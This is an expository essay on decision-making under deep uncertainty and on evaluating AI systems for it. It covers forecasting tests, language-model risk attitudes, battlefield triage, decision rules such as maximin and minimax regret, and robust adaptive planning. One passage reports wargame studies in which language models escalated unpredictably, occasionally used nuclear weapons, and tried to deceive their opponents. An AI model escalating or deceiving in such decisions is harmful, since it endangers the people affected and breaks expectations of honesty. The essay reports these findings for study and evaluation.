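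AI companies say that their systems can do this too. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic claims that the most advanced models now formulate their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities of the answers. Listing questions is easy, so a test should measure whether the list includes the ones that turn out to be important. People and AI systems could be given the same briefing on a live decision and asked for the 20 developments most worth watching. A year later, judges who do not know who wrote which list would count how many of the events that changed the decision appear on each. Any of those events missing from every list would show how much both people and AI systems overlook.

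Questions about the effects of an action can be harder for AI systems, even when they look ordinary. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if a certain party wins an election. A causal forecast is about whether the victory would cause the recession. The two can differ because an economy that is already failing may cause both the victory and the recession. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its experts think the systems have improved since but still trail the best superforecasters.

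Causal forecasts are closest to what Felin and Holweg say machines cannot make, but researchers cannot rerun history to check them. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its true effect, then compare that with the forecast. Because the game has fixed rules, success in it would not necessarily carry over to real policy, but a system that cannot trace causes in a closed game is unlikely to manage it in an economy.

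The record of forecasting AI progress fits part of Felin and Holweg's argument. Forecasters usually do best by starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting a little. For AI progress, this method has repeatedly produced forecasts that were too low, and people who reasoned from a theory about the effects of more computing power have often done better. But the best human forecasters made the same mistake as the AI systems, so the weakness seems to come from extrapolating from the past rather than from being a machine.

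### Choices when the probabilities are missing

A decision-maker may have to act without knowing the probabilities. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between two gambles with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and the other with an unknown chance. The model chose the known gamble almost every time, a preference called ambiguity aversion. People often prefer known odds too.

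If one treats the unknown chance as 50%, the two gambles have the same expected value, so the model's preference did not reduce its expected winnings. The choice cannot distinguish a strong aversion to unknown odds from a habit of breaking ties in favour of the known gamble. To tell them apart, one could raise the prize on the unknown gamble until the model switched. If the known gamble pays $100, a model that switches at $105 has a harmless habit, but one that still refuses at $200 is turning down an expected $100 for an expected $50.

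The wording of the prompt strongly affected the model's attitude to risk. When the researchers told it to act as though mildly afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, including very good ones with known odds. A prompt that described sadness slightly increased its aversion to unknown odds, although sadness reduces that aversion in people. A frightened tone in the documents a system reads might conceivably have a similar effect, so a buyer should test the system's decision on both calm and alarming versions of the same facts.

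Reports to decision-makers also tend to use words such as "likely" where a model would need a number. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested in three steps how such words affect a language model's choices.

1. The researchers had each model choose between lotteries with stated probabilities, and estimated its attitudes to risk and loss from the choices.
2. They worked out what number each phrase stood for by offering a stated chance of a prize against a "likely" chance of the same prize. Suppose a model takes the stated chance in 30 of 100 trials when it is 60%, and in 80 of 100 when it is 70%. It would be evenly split at about 64%, so that is what "likely" means to this model.
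3. They put the phrases into the original lotteries in place of the nearest numbers.

In the third step, the phrases disrupted the models' choices and changed the attitudes that the researchers estimated from them, whereas a consistent chooser should have behaved much as before. Some estimates had been odd even with plain numbers. People typically weigh a loss about 2.6 times as heavily as an equal gain. The figure was 4.0 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.01 for two small open models, which would mean that those two gave losses almost no weight. Wang and colleagues interpret such extreme values as a sign of irregular choices rather than real attitudes to loss.

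These findings concern small or cheap models. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, the open models that Wang and colleagues tested have between 7 and 32 billion, and the two commercial ones were economy versions from 2025. The researchers also forbade the commercial models to calculate expected values, which nobody would do in practice. The results are a good reason to run these tests on a new system, but they don't reliably predict how it will do, because much stronger models are now available.

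### Decisions with no answer key

Some decisions have no known right answer to score against, even afterwards. A medic with two badly wounded patients and time to treat one will never learn what would have happened had she chosen the other, and equally experienced medics may disagree about what she should have done. In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called In the Moment to evaluate automated decision-makers on such decisions, beginning with battlefield triage. Researchers describe trusted human decision-makers by attributes that shape their choices, such as how much risk they accept. Developers then try to make an algorithm decide as a person with those attributes would. Evaluators compare the algorithm's choices with people's and test whether experts would hand decisions over to it without knowing whether they are judging a human or an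 algorithm.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Brian Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. It shows that instructions in a prompt can move open language models towards one attribute or another. This is useful if a hospital or an army knows what kind of decision-maker it wants. People must still decide which attributes are right for the situation, which is a large part of the judgement.

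Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play several countries at once. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and tried to deceive them, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw.

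These results are alarming, but without a human comparison nobody can say that the models escalated too much. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. The models' choices depended on the model used and on whether it simulated a discussion between the players before deciding. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to those choices. The experts were also playing a game, so their choices don't show what leaders would do when lives are at stake. The models' sensitivity to set-up is a more useful finding than the comparison with experts, because it is a fault whatever the right decision is.

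Giving a model more time to reason may not improve its judgement. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) collected 7,875 answers from seven models in a test with preregistered hypotheses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on deeply uncertain questions, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, but not on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was less clear in the two most advanced systems and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy on an open-ended dilemma depends on what the scorer accepts as a good answer, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

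### What agreement with experts can establish

Where there is no answer key, developers often report how often a system agrees with experts. Suppose it agrees in 95 of 100 triage cases, but 90 of the 100 are so clear that anyone would decide them the same way. If the system matches the experts in only 5 of the 10 hard cases that call for judgement, it does no better on those than a coin toss between two options. Evaluators also need to know how often the experts agree with one another. If two medics agree on 6 of the 10 hard cases, a system that matches each of them on 6 is about as close to them as they are to each other.

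Agreement with experts would be evidence that the system decides like an expert, but not that it decides well. The system and the experts may make the same mistake, and a system that is better than the experts will lose marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. In the Kickstarter tournament, the top models were more accurate than all three investors, but their rankings had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.58 with the investors', so without the final sums raised they might have looked like mediocre investors.

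Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, suggests checking whether a system's choices are consistent with one another, which requires neither experts nor outcomes. His measure, α, describes how strongly choices follow expected utility. For two options with expected utilities U₁ and U₂, the probability of choosing the first is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(U₁ − U₂)))

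Suppose the first option's utility is higher by 0.1. At α = 0 the system chooses at random, at α = 10 it takes the better option 73% of the time, and at α = 50 it does so 99% of the time. The utilities depend on the system's own beliefs and values, so a system can score well even if its beliefs are badly wrong. The researcher has to estimate those beliefs and values from the same choices, usually with little precision. Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with insurance claims and with gambles whose odds were partly unknown. He uses it to compare a system's behaviour under different settings, not to rank models by rationality.

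Testing for consistency and for agreement with experts can reveal a bad system, but a system can pass both tests and still be wrong. The most informative cases are those where the system and the experts disagree. A reviewer can remove the names from both decisions, give them and the reasons for them to a second group of experts, and ask which decision they would defend and what fact would change their minds. If there is such a fact, the reviewer may be able to check it before anyone has to act.

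## Choosing when probabilities cannot be pinned down

An operator may know from testing how an AI system behaves in familiar conditions but not how likely those conditions are to last. She can choose a single probability anyway and calculate with it, or she can use a decision rule that works with a range of probabilities or with none. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for a century about whether it is ever rational to do without a single probability.

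### The case for always naming a probability

Ramsey and de Finetti, who held that bets reveal degrees of belief, also argued that those degrees must behave like probabilities. Suppose a woman will buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and will do the same with a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $120 and collects $100, so she loses $20 whatever the weather. If she had priced each ticket at $40, he could have bought both from her for $80 and collected $100. She can avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100, which means that her degrees of belief add up to one. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

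In *Radical Uncertainty*, an article summarising his book with King, Kay disputes many economists' conclusion that people can put a probability on anything. He argues that rational people do not bet on most things. Someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person offered it, and "I don't know" is a sensible reply.

The trap depends on the woman's willingness to take either side at one price. Suppose she will pay at most $30 for the rain ticket and sell it for no less than $60, and her limits for the dry ticket are $40 and $70. Buying both costs her at most $70, and selling both brings in at least $130, so the bookmaker cannot trap her. To avoid certain losses, her prices must be consistent with each other, but she does not need a single price for each event.

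Another of Kay's arguments is weaker. He thinks it meaningless to give a probability of 0.7 to the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because either it is the capital or it isn't. But if someone gives 0.7 to a hundred such statements and about 70 turn out to be true, other people can rely on her numbers.

Forecasting tournaments apply the same test to one-off political events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the argument that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has precedents depends on the comparison group. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding the probabilities to be as coarse as ordinary verbal phrases made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasters' fine distinctions therefore carried information, at least on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

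Rare disasters are harder to assess with forecasts, and the former trader Nassim Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" as a guide to extreme risks. One problem is that a yes-or-no forecast gives the chance that losses will exceed a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If outbreaks that large would kill an average of 2 million people for one disease and 50 million for the other, the expected deaths from such outbreaks are 20,000 for the first and 500,000 for the second.

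Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The questions concerned the near future, and the question writers chose events with a likelihood between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that training and selecting forecasters will probably help less and less as events become rarer. They say their opponents also object that it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about the rarest events.

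Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that precaution needs probabilities. Someone can invent a worst-case story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. If every story counted, anyone could veto anything, and counting only some of them means judging the rest too improbable.

Tetlock and colleagues use hypothetical accuracy curves to show how false alarms increase as forecasters try to catch more threats. To catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. To catch 99% of threats, they would do so in 90% and 96% of harmless cases, respectively. Better forecasting therefore helps a great deal at the first threshold but very little at the second. An institution that must miss almost nothing may gain more by reducing the harm false alarms cause than by hiring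 better forecasters.

The argument from precaution shows that people have to compare likelihoods, but not that they need exact ones. They can dismiss a story if they are confident that its probability is below, say, one in a million.

### A bet that no single probability explains

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which many sensible people break Savage's axioms. In the version on the teaching site EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. A player chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

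Many people take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Let b be the probability of black. Preferring red to black implies that b is less than 1/3. The probability of "red or yellow" is 1 − b, and that of "black or yellow" is 2/3, so the second choice implies

2/3 > 1 − b, so b > 1/3

No value of b satisfies both conditions. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern either, since all four bets have the same two prizes.

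Savage's axioms require the player to ignore any state in which her options pay the same. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first choice and $100 on either bet in the second. If she ignores yellow, both choices are between red and black, so she should pick the same colour each time. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that people who choose differently do so deliberately, and that a simple rule describes their behaviour.

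Their preferences can still cost them money. Suppose a player holds one ticket on black and another on "red or yellow". Exactly one will pay, so she is certain of $100. Judging each ticket alone, she would pay $1 to swap black for red, and another $1 to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". She would still be certain of $100 but would have spent $2. She can avoid the loss by considering her tickets together, but a machine that decides cases one at a time would do this only if its designers had provided for it.

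Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, but that does not help him here, because the urn is one. It has three colours and two prizes, and only the probabilities are unknown.

Later experiments suggest that the dislike of unknown odds is real but usually mild. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the chance of red at which people no longer cared which colour they bet on. The choices best fitted the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. Aversion to unknown odds was secondary.

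*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three assets at changing prices. Each asset paid only if its own state, one of three, came up. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. In a matching experiment, 168 people knew that all three probabilities were one third.

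The researchers scored each person's choices by how far her budgets would have to shrink before the choices stopped conflicting with a theory. A score of 0.9 means that conflicting choices wasted up to a tenth of her money. Choices fitted expected utility about as well when probabilities were unknown as when they were known. With unknown probabilities, however, only 28.6% of the subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2% did for a broad class of theories that allow several probabilities at once. Part of this gap was inevitable because a broader class can never fit worse, but with known probabilities the main alternatives to expected utility had much less room to improve on it.

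These findings describe how people choose, which does not settle how an operator should choose. The subjects also had no reason to think one unknown state more likely than the other, so equal probabilities were a natural guess. An operator who wonders whether conditions will change has no such symmetry to justify that guess.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose the operator runs a power grid and must decide who will reroute electricity after faults in the coming year. The options are an AI system acting alone, an AI system with an engineer approving each step, or engineers doing everything by hand. Conditions may stay familiar or change, for instance if new solar farms alter power flows. Payoffs are measured in points that combine costs and harm.

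| Option | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 100 | −100 |
| Automation with review | 70 | 20 |
| Manual decision | 40 | 40 |

If p is the probability of familiar conditions, full automation has an expected value of 200p − 100, automation with review has 50p + 20, and manual decision has 40. At p = 0.9 these are 80, 65 and 40, so an operator who trusts that estimate should automate fully. The first two expressions are equal when 150p = 120, or p = 0.8. Full automation is best above 0.8, review is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and engineers should decide manually below 0.4. The operator therefore only needs to know which of these ranges p lies in, and the rules below are for cases where she cannot tell.

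With no evidence at all, she might apply the principle of insufficient reason and set p at 0.5. The expected values are then 0, 45 and 40, so review is the best option. But if she splits "changed conditions" into changes in supply and changes in demand, with the same payoffs in each, there are three possibilities and p falls to one third. The expected values of the two kinds of automation fall to about −33 and 37, so the manual decision, at 40, is now best. The best option changes only because she divided the possibilities differently.

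The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule in the 1940s that needs no probabilities. Maximin ranks each option a by its worst payoff over all the states s:

choose the a with the largest min over s of v(a, s)

The worst payoffs are −100, 20 and 40, so the operator chooses the manual decision. The rule is extremely cautious because she must choose as if an opponent would see her choice and then pick the worst state for it.

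Savage (1951) proposed comparing regrets instead. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the option's own:

r(a, s) = max over b of v(b, s) − v(a, s)

and the operator chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In familiar conditions the best payoff is 100, so the regrets are 0, 30 and 60. In changed conditions the best is 40, and they are 140, 20 and 0. The largest regrets are 140, 30 and 60, and minimax regret therefore favours review. The attitude here is that of someone who expects others to judge her with hindsight, since a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

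The economist Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, let the decision-maker state how pessimistic she is. A weight α between 0 and 1 goes on the worst payoff and the rest on the best:

H(a) = α · min over s of v(a, s) + (1 − α) · max over s of v(a, s)

Full automation scores 100 − 200α, review 70 − 50α and the manual decision 40. The operator automates fully if α is below 0.2, chooses review if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and leaves the decision to engineers if it is higher. These limits are the earlier ones in reverse because α works like a probability of change when there are only two states and no option does better in changed conditions than in familiar ones. An operator who sets α at 0.1 is therefore acting as if the probability of change were 10%, even if she says she has no idea what it is.

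Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave a formal basis to a rule that uses a set of probabilities, meaning all those compatible with the evidence. Maxmin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set P:

choose the a with the largest min over p in P of the sum over s of p(s) · v(a, s)

Suppose the grid's records are compatible with any p from 0.6 to 0.95. The lowest expected values are 20, 50 and 40, all at p = 0.6, so the operator chooses review, which has the highest of the three. She is cautious about the probabilities rather than the outcomes, so an unlikely bad outcome counts for less than under maximin. The same rule explains the bets on the urn. If the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest expected values are $33 for red, $0 for black, $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore favours red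 over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

| Rule | Full automation | Review | Manual | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at p = 0.9 | 80 | 65 | 40 | Full automation |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −100 | 20 | 40 | Manual |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 140 | 30 | 60 | Review |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0 | 45 | 40 | Review |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.6 to 0.95 | 20 | 50 | 40 | Review |

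In this example, the last rule depends only on the lower end of the range, so evidence that p might be as high as 0.99 would not change the choice. Two later rules give the upper end some influence. One applies Hurwicz's weight, α, to the lowest and highest expected values in the set. These are 20 and 90 for full automation, and 50 and 67.5 for review. The operator therefore automates if α is below about 0.43. When Dembo and colleagues fitted this kind of rule to their subjects, the best weights clustered just above one half, which is mild pessimism.

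The other, the smooth model, applies a curve to the expected values across the set and then averages the results. The curve shrinks differences between high values and stretches those between low ones. Suppose the operator gives a 70% weight to p = 0.95 and 30% to p = 0.6. Ordinary averaging gives 69 for full automation and 62 for review. If she averages the logarithms of the expected values and converts back, full automation falls to 57 and review stays at 62, so she would choose review. But she must now judge how likely each value of p is, which may be no easier for someone who could not settle on a single value.

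The operator can use the set more modestly, to discard any option that is not best for any probability in it. This rules out doing everything by hand, which is best only when p is below 0.4, and leaves the other two options. To choose between them, she should look for evidence about whether p is above 0.8.

### Objections to the rules

Maximin ignores everything except the worst payoff. If review were worth 7,000 points in familiar conditions instead of 70, an operator using the rule would still send the work to engineers, because the worst payoff from review is 20 and the worst from engineers is 40. This caution is reasonable if nobody could recover from the worst outcome, or if an attacker is choosing the state. In other cases, the operator has to leave far-fetched disasters out of the payoff table to get a sensible answer, and deciding which ones are far-fetched requires the tacit judgement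 of probability that Tetlock and colleagues describe.

Minimax regret can change its ranking when someone adds an option that nobody would take. Suppose the operator could also keep a team of emergency specialists in the control room all year, worth 90 points in changed conditions and −50 in familiar ones. The best payoff in changed conditions is now 90, and the largest regrets become 190 for full automation, 70 for review, 60 for the manual decision and 150 for the specialists. She rejects the specialists, but adding them as an option has changed her choice from review to the manual decision. One defence is that a new option shows what she could have achieved and that a later inquiry would certainly bring it up, but this applies only to options she could really have taken. A useful check is to remove each rejected option in turn and see whether the choice stays the same.

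Sets of probabilities have a stranger problem, which philosophers call dilation: learning something can widen the range. Suppose a committee has voted in secret on a motion, and the evidence is compatible with any probability q from 10% to 90% that it passed. A friend who knows the result tosses a fair coin out of sight. He then says truthfully whether the two "match", which they do if the coin landed heads and the motion passed, or if it landed tails and the motion failed. The chance of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, or one half, so

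P(heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

Before he spoke, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now it is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If he had said that they did not match, the probability of heads would have been 1 − q, which covers the same range. Someone who judges by the lowest expected value would value a $100 ticket on heads at $50 before the message and at $10 after it, whichever message she heard, so she might even pay not to hear it.

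The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that upper and lower limits do not fully represent what a person believes, because in this theory she updates every probability in the set separately. After hearing "match", she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the motion passes, so a ticket on heads and a ticket against the motion are together worth exactly $100. The range for heads alone does not show this. She has learnt something, but selling the heads ticket for $11 would still be foolish. Before the toss, a plan to keep it whatever her friend says has an expected value of $50 under every probability in the set.

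Sequences of decisions cause similar trouble. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if a certain event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If the event's probability is anywhere from 10% to 80%, the first bet could have an expected value as low as −$5 and the second as low as −$7.50, so a person who applies maxmin to each bet alone will refuse both and miss the certain $5. Elga concludes that rational people have exact probabilities. Chandler replies that at least one version of the theory of sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker principle about sequences, and that Elga has not justified his stronger one.

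The practical remedy for an automated system is to apply the rule once, to a policy for all the cases, rather than to each case separately. Otherwise, a grid system that handles a thousand faults a year could reject a thousand small risks that largely cancel out.

Finally, the range is itself a judgement, and an operator who cannot defend 0.9 as the probability of familiar conditions may also struggle to defend exactly 0.6 as the lowest reasonable one. Under maxmin, however, she chooses review for any lower limit between 0.4 and 0.8, so she only has to show that the limit lies between those figures, which is much easier. The range becomes a real difficulty when its lower end is close to 0.8, and then maxmin gives her no more security than a single number would.

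Engineers can build either rule into a learned predictor. The system follows expected value if it automates whenever its best estimate of p is above 0.8, and maxmin if it automates only when the lower limit of its range for p is above 0.8.

### Outcomes that are not in the table

All these rules depend on which states the table lists. Maximin takes the worst of the listed states, regret compares options within each listed state, and every probability distribution in a set divides a total of one among the listed states. Suppose the operator had forgotten that an epidemic might keep the engineers at home, and that in an epidemic full automation is worth 60 points, review −150 and the manual decision −200. Once the epidemic is added, the worst payoffs are −100, −150 and −200 respectively, and maximin switches from the manual decision to full automation. The largest regrets are 140, 210 and 260,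 so minimax regret also chooses full automation. If the epidemic's probability is at most 1%, maxmin expected utility still favours review, with a lowest expected value of 48. Sets of probabilities thus limit the damage from omitting an unlikely state, but the operator can set the 1% limit only after she has thought of epidemics.

Economists and philosophers have studied how to revise beliefs on discovering such a possibility. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities:

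p_new(s) / p_new(t) = p_old(s) / p_old(t)

If the operator had assigned a probability of 0.9 to familiar conditions and 0.1 to changed ones, and now assigns 0.05 to an epidemic, the first two probabilities shrink to 0.855 and 0.095, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The 0.05 has to come from evidence about epidemics, because the formula does not determine it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. The planner with the missionaries' boat might first think of leaks when he notices that the hull is rotten. If the oars are as old as the hull, he should now raise the probability of a snapped oar relative to that of a thunderstorm, so keeping their ratio fixed would be a mistake. Karni and Vierø's formula is therefore a reasonable default only when the discovery gives no information about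 the rest of the table.

A decision-maker can reserve some probability for outcomes she has not thought of, even before she discovers any of them. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about disagreements over AI risk, recommends this for unfamiliar subjects. For example, someone two centuries ago wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have considered computer science. The post suggests estimating the reserved probability from the evidence behind the model, such as how long one has studied the subject and how many of one's predictions have succeeded. An operator who has sorted a log of incidents by type can use the rate at which new types appear. One reader of the post added that reserving this probability is not reassuring in itself, since the unknown outcomes may be worse than the known ones.

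The operator can calculate how much worse they would have to be. Suppose she keeps p at 0.9 for the listed states and assigns a 2% probability to everything else. The listed states then contribute 0.98 × 80 = 78.4 points to full automation and 0.98 × 65 = 63.7 to review. Full automation stays ahead unless review beats it in the unlisted cases by an average of more than 14.7 / 0.02 = 735 points, over seven times the largest loss in the table. If she assigns 10% instead, the threshold is only 135 points, not much more than review's 120-point advantage in changed conditions. She still can't describe the missing outcomes, but she can ask how much an engineer would help when something happens that neither she nor the system's developers foresaw.

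## Testing a plan against many possible futures

An operator who cannot settle on a probability for the future can start with a plan and search for the conditions in which it would fail. She then has to decide whether she can accept that risk, but she does not have to predict which future will occur. This reverses the usual order, which is to forecast first and then choose the plan that best suits the forecast.

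### From forecasting to looking for failures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed this idea into a method called robust decision-making while at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recounts how in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmissions, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the forecasts were good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which. A varied set of forecasts can still help someone choose a plan that would work under most of them.

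Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, and also by the standards of people who want different things. Experienced people often test plans this way in their heads, as Klein's fire commanders did. But Klein found that these mental simulations rarely involve more than three variables or six steps, so Lempert and colleagues use a computer for anything more complicated.

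The analysts begin by setting out the decision-makers' options, the factors outside their control, how the two together produce results, and how to measure success. They may include several rival accounts of how the system works, so people who disagree about the model can still take part. The computer then runs each plan under hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions, leaving out any that contradict what is known, and searches for plausible futures in which a favoured plan fails. The analysts revise the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. When they cannot improve it further, they show the decision-makers which weaknesses remain and what removing them would require.

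### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. The power-grid operator is now planning ten years ahead and aims to restore power within an hour after 95% of faults. Under Plan A, an AI system reroutes electricity on its own, and six engineers handle the faults it cannot solve. Under Plan B, twenty engineers approve every step. Plan C starts like Plan A, but the operator begins training more engineers once demand for electricity reaches a set level. Her analysts create 1,000 futures by varying demand, storms, equipment failures, staff turnover and the AI system's error rate, then test all three plans in each.

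| Plan | Futures in which it meets the target | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | All 100 in which demand doubles |
| B | 850 | 150 with no obvious common feature |
| C | 980 | 20 in which demand doubles in less than four years |

In a small table anyone can see what Plan A's failures have in common. When there are dozens of factors, analysts use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a simple condition that separates the failures from the successes. They judge the condition by what share of the failures meet it and what share of the futures that meet it are failures. For Plan A, "demand doubles" scores 100% on both. Suppose the best condition for Plan B is "severe storms and high staff turnover", which 60 futures meet. Plan B fails in 30 of them, which is half of those futures but only 20% of the plan's 150 failures. The operator therefore knows what to watch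 for under Plan A but not under Plan B. The analysts should check any condition they find on new runs, because an algorithm that tries enough combinations will find some patterns that arise by chance.

Plan A succeeds in 90% of the futures and Plan B in 85%, but these percentages depend on how many futures of each kind the analysts included, so they can't be read as the plans' chances of success. The analysts made demand double in 100 of the futures. If they had made it double in 500, Plan A would have succeeded in only 500, even though the grid was the same.

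Let q be the real probability that demand will double. Plan A succeeds with probability 1 − q. Plan B succeeds with probability 85%, provided that its failures are equally common whether or not demand doubles and that the analysts have weighted the other factors realistically. Plan A is therefore more likely to meet the target if q is below 15%, and Plan B is more likely to if q is above 15%. The operator can look for evidence of which is true, such as how many data centres have applied for a connection. She should also ask how bad the failures are, since a year of long power cuts and a narrow miss each count as one failure.

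Lempert and colleagues allow analysts to put probabilities on the futures, but prefer them to wait until only a few important uncertainties remain. The analysts then work out how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, and the 15% is a figure of this kind.

### Adaptive plans and triggers

Plan C is an adaptive plan, which means it specifies in advance how it will change as new information arrives. Demand is its signpost, the quantity the operator monitors. The trigger is the level of demand at which she must act.

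The trigger has to leave enough time for the action to work. Suppose six engineers can cope until demand reaches twice today's level, and training more takes two years. If demand grows by a steady 10% a year, she has to start training when it reaches 2 / 1.1² = 1.65 times today's level. If it grows by 20% a year, she has to start at 2 / 1.2² = 1.39 times. She chooses the lower trigger, which protects her unless demand grows faster than 20% a year. But it also causes more false alarms, because in some futures demand will pass 1.39 times today's level and then stop growing, leaving her with engineers she did not need.

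Suppose these and other extra costs make Plan C £4 million more expensive than Plan A, and missing the target would cost £200 million. If Plan C would prevent a miss in four out of five cases where demand doubles, it saves an average of 0.8 × 200 × q, or 160q million pounds. It is worth the extra cost if q is above 2.5%. She may be confident that q is above 2.5% even if she has no idea whether it is 5% or 30%.

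Lempert and colleagues arrived at an adaptive plan in much the same way when they tried their method on global economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They rejected a series of candidates after finding futures in which each did badly. Their final plan sets environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusts policy each year to reach them, but relaxes the effort if the cost exceeds a limit, which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call a safety valve in *Shaping the Future*. Compared with the alternatives, the plan did well across a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. They acknowledge that the simulator was too simple for anyone to act on the results. The exercise showed that the method can find and repair weaknesses in a plan, but it could not show that governments using the method would make better decisions.

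The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is an adaptive plan for London's tidal flood defences. It leaves open whether London will eventually improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one further downstream. The agency monitors indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the timetable as the evidence changes. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to choose the long-term option by about 2040, so London avoids paying now for a barrier it may not need but must keep suitable land free.

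Waiting is valuable when an action is hard to reverse, but only if the decision-maker will soon learn more. Suppose the grid operator could save £3 million a year by dismissing some of her engineers, but rehiring them would cost £30 million. If another year will show whether she needs them, keeping them until then costs £3 million and removes the risk of paying £30 million. She should wait if the chance of needing them is above 10%.

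An adaptive plan can also fail because nobody acts when the trigger is reached. Whoever runs the grid in six years may have no money for training, or may argue that the rise in demand is temporary. When the operator adopts the plan, she can reduce this risk by naming the person who must act and setting the money aside.

### Info-gap theory and its critics

Another way to test a plan is to start from a best guess and ask how wrong it could be before the plan stopped giving an acceptable result. This is the central idea of info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for cases where nobody knows how large the error might be. The robustness of a plan d is

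α̂(d) = the largest α for which r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(α, û)

Here û is the best guess, U(α, û) is the set of all values within a distance α of it, r(d, u) is the plan's result if the true value is u, and r* is the worst result the decision-maker will accept. She prefers the plan with the larger α̂.

Which option is more robust can depend on r*. In the earlier choice about rerouting, full automation was worth 200p − 100 points and automation with review 50p + 20, where p was the probability of familiar conditions. Suppose the best guess for p is 0.9. If the operator requires an expected value of at least 50 points, review remains acceptable down to p = 0.6 and full automation only down to 0.75, so review is more robust. If she requires 70, full automation is acceptable down to 0.85, while review falls short even at 0.9. To use the theory, she therefore has to state the value she requires,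 and she can then see how much less error in p each option can tolerate if she requires more.

The Australian mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that info-gap theory measures robustness only around the best guess, and is therefore "utterly unsuitable" when the guess is poor and the range of possible values is vast.

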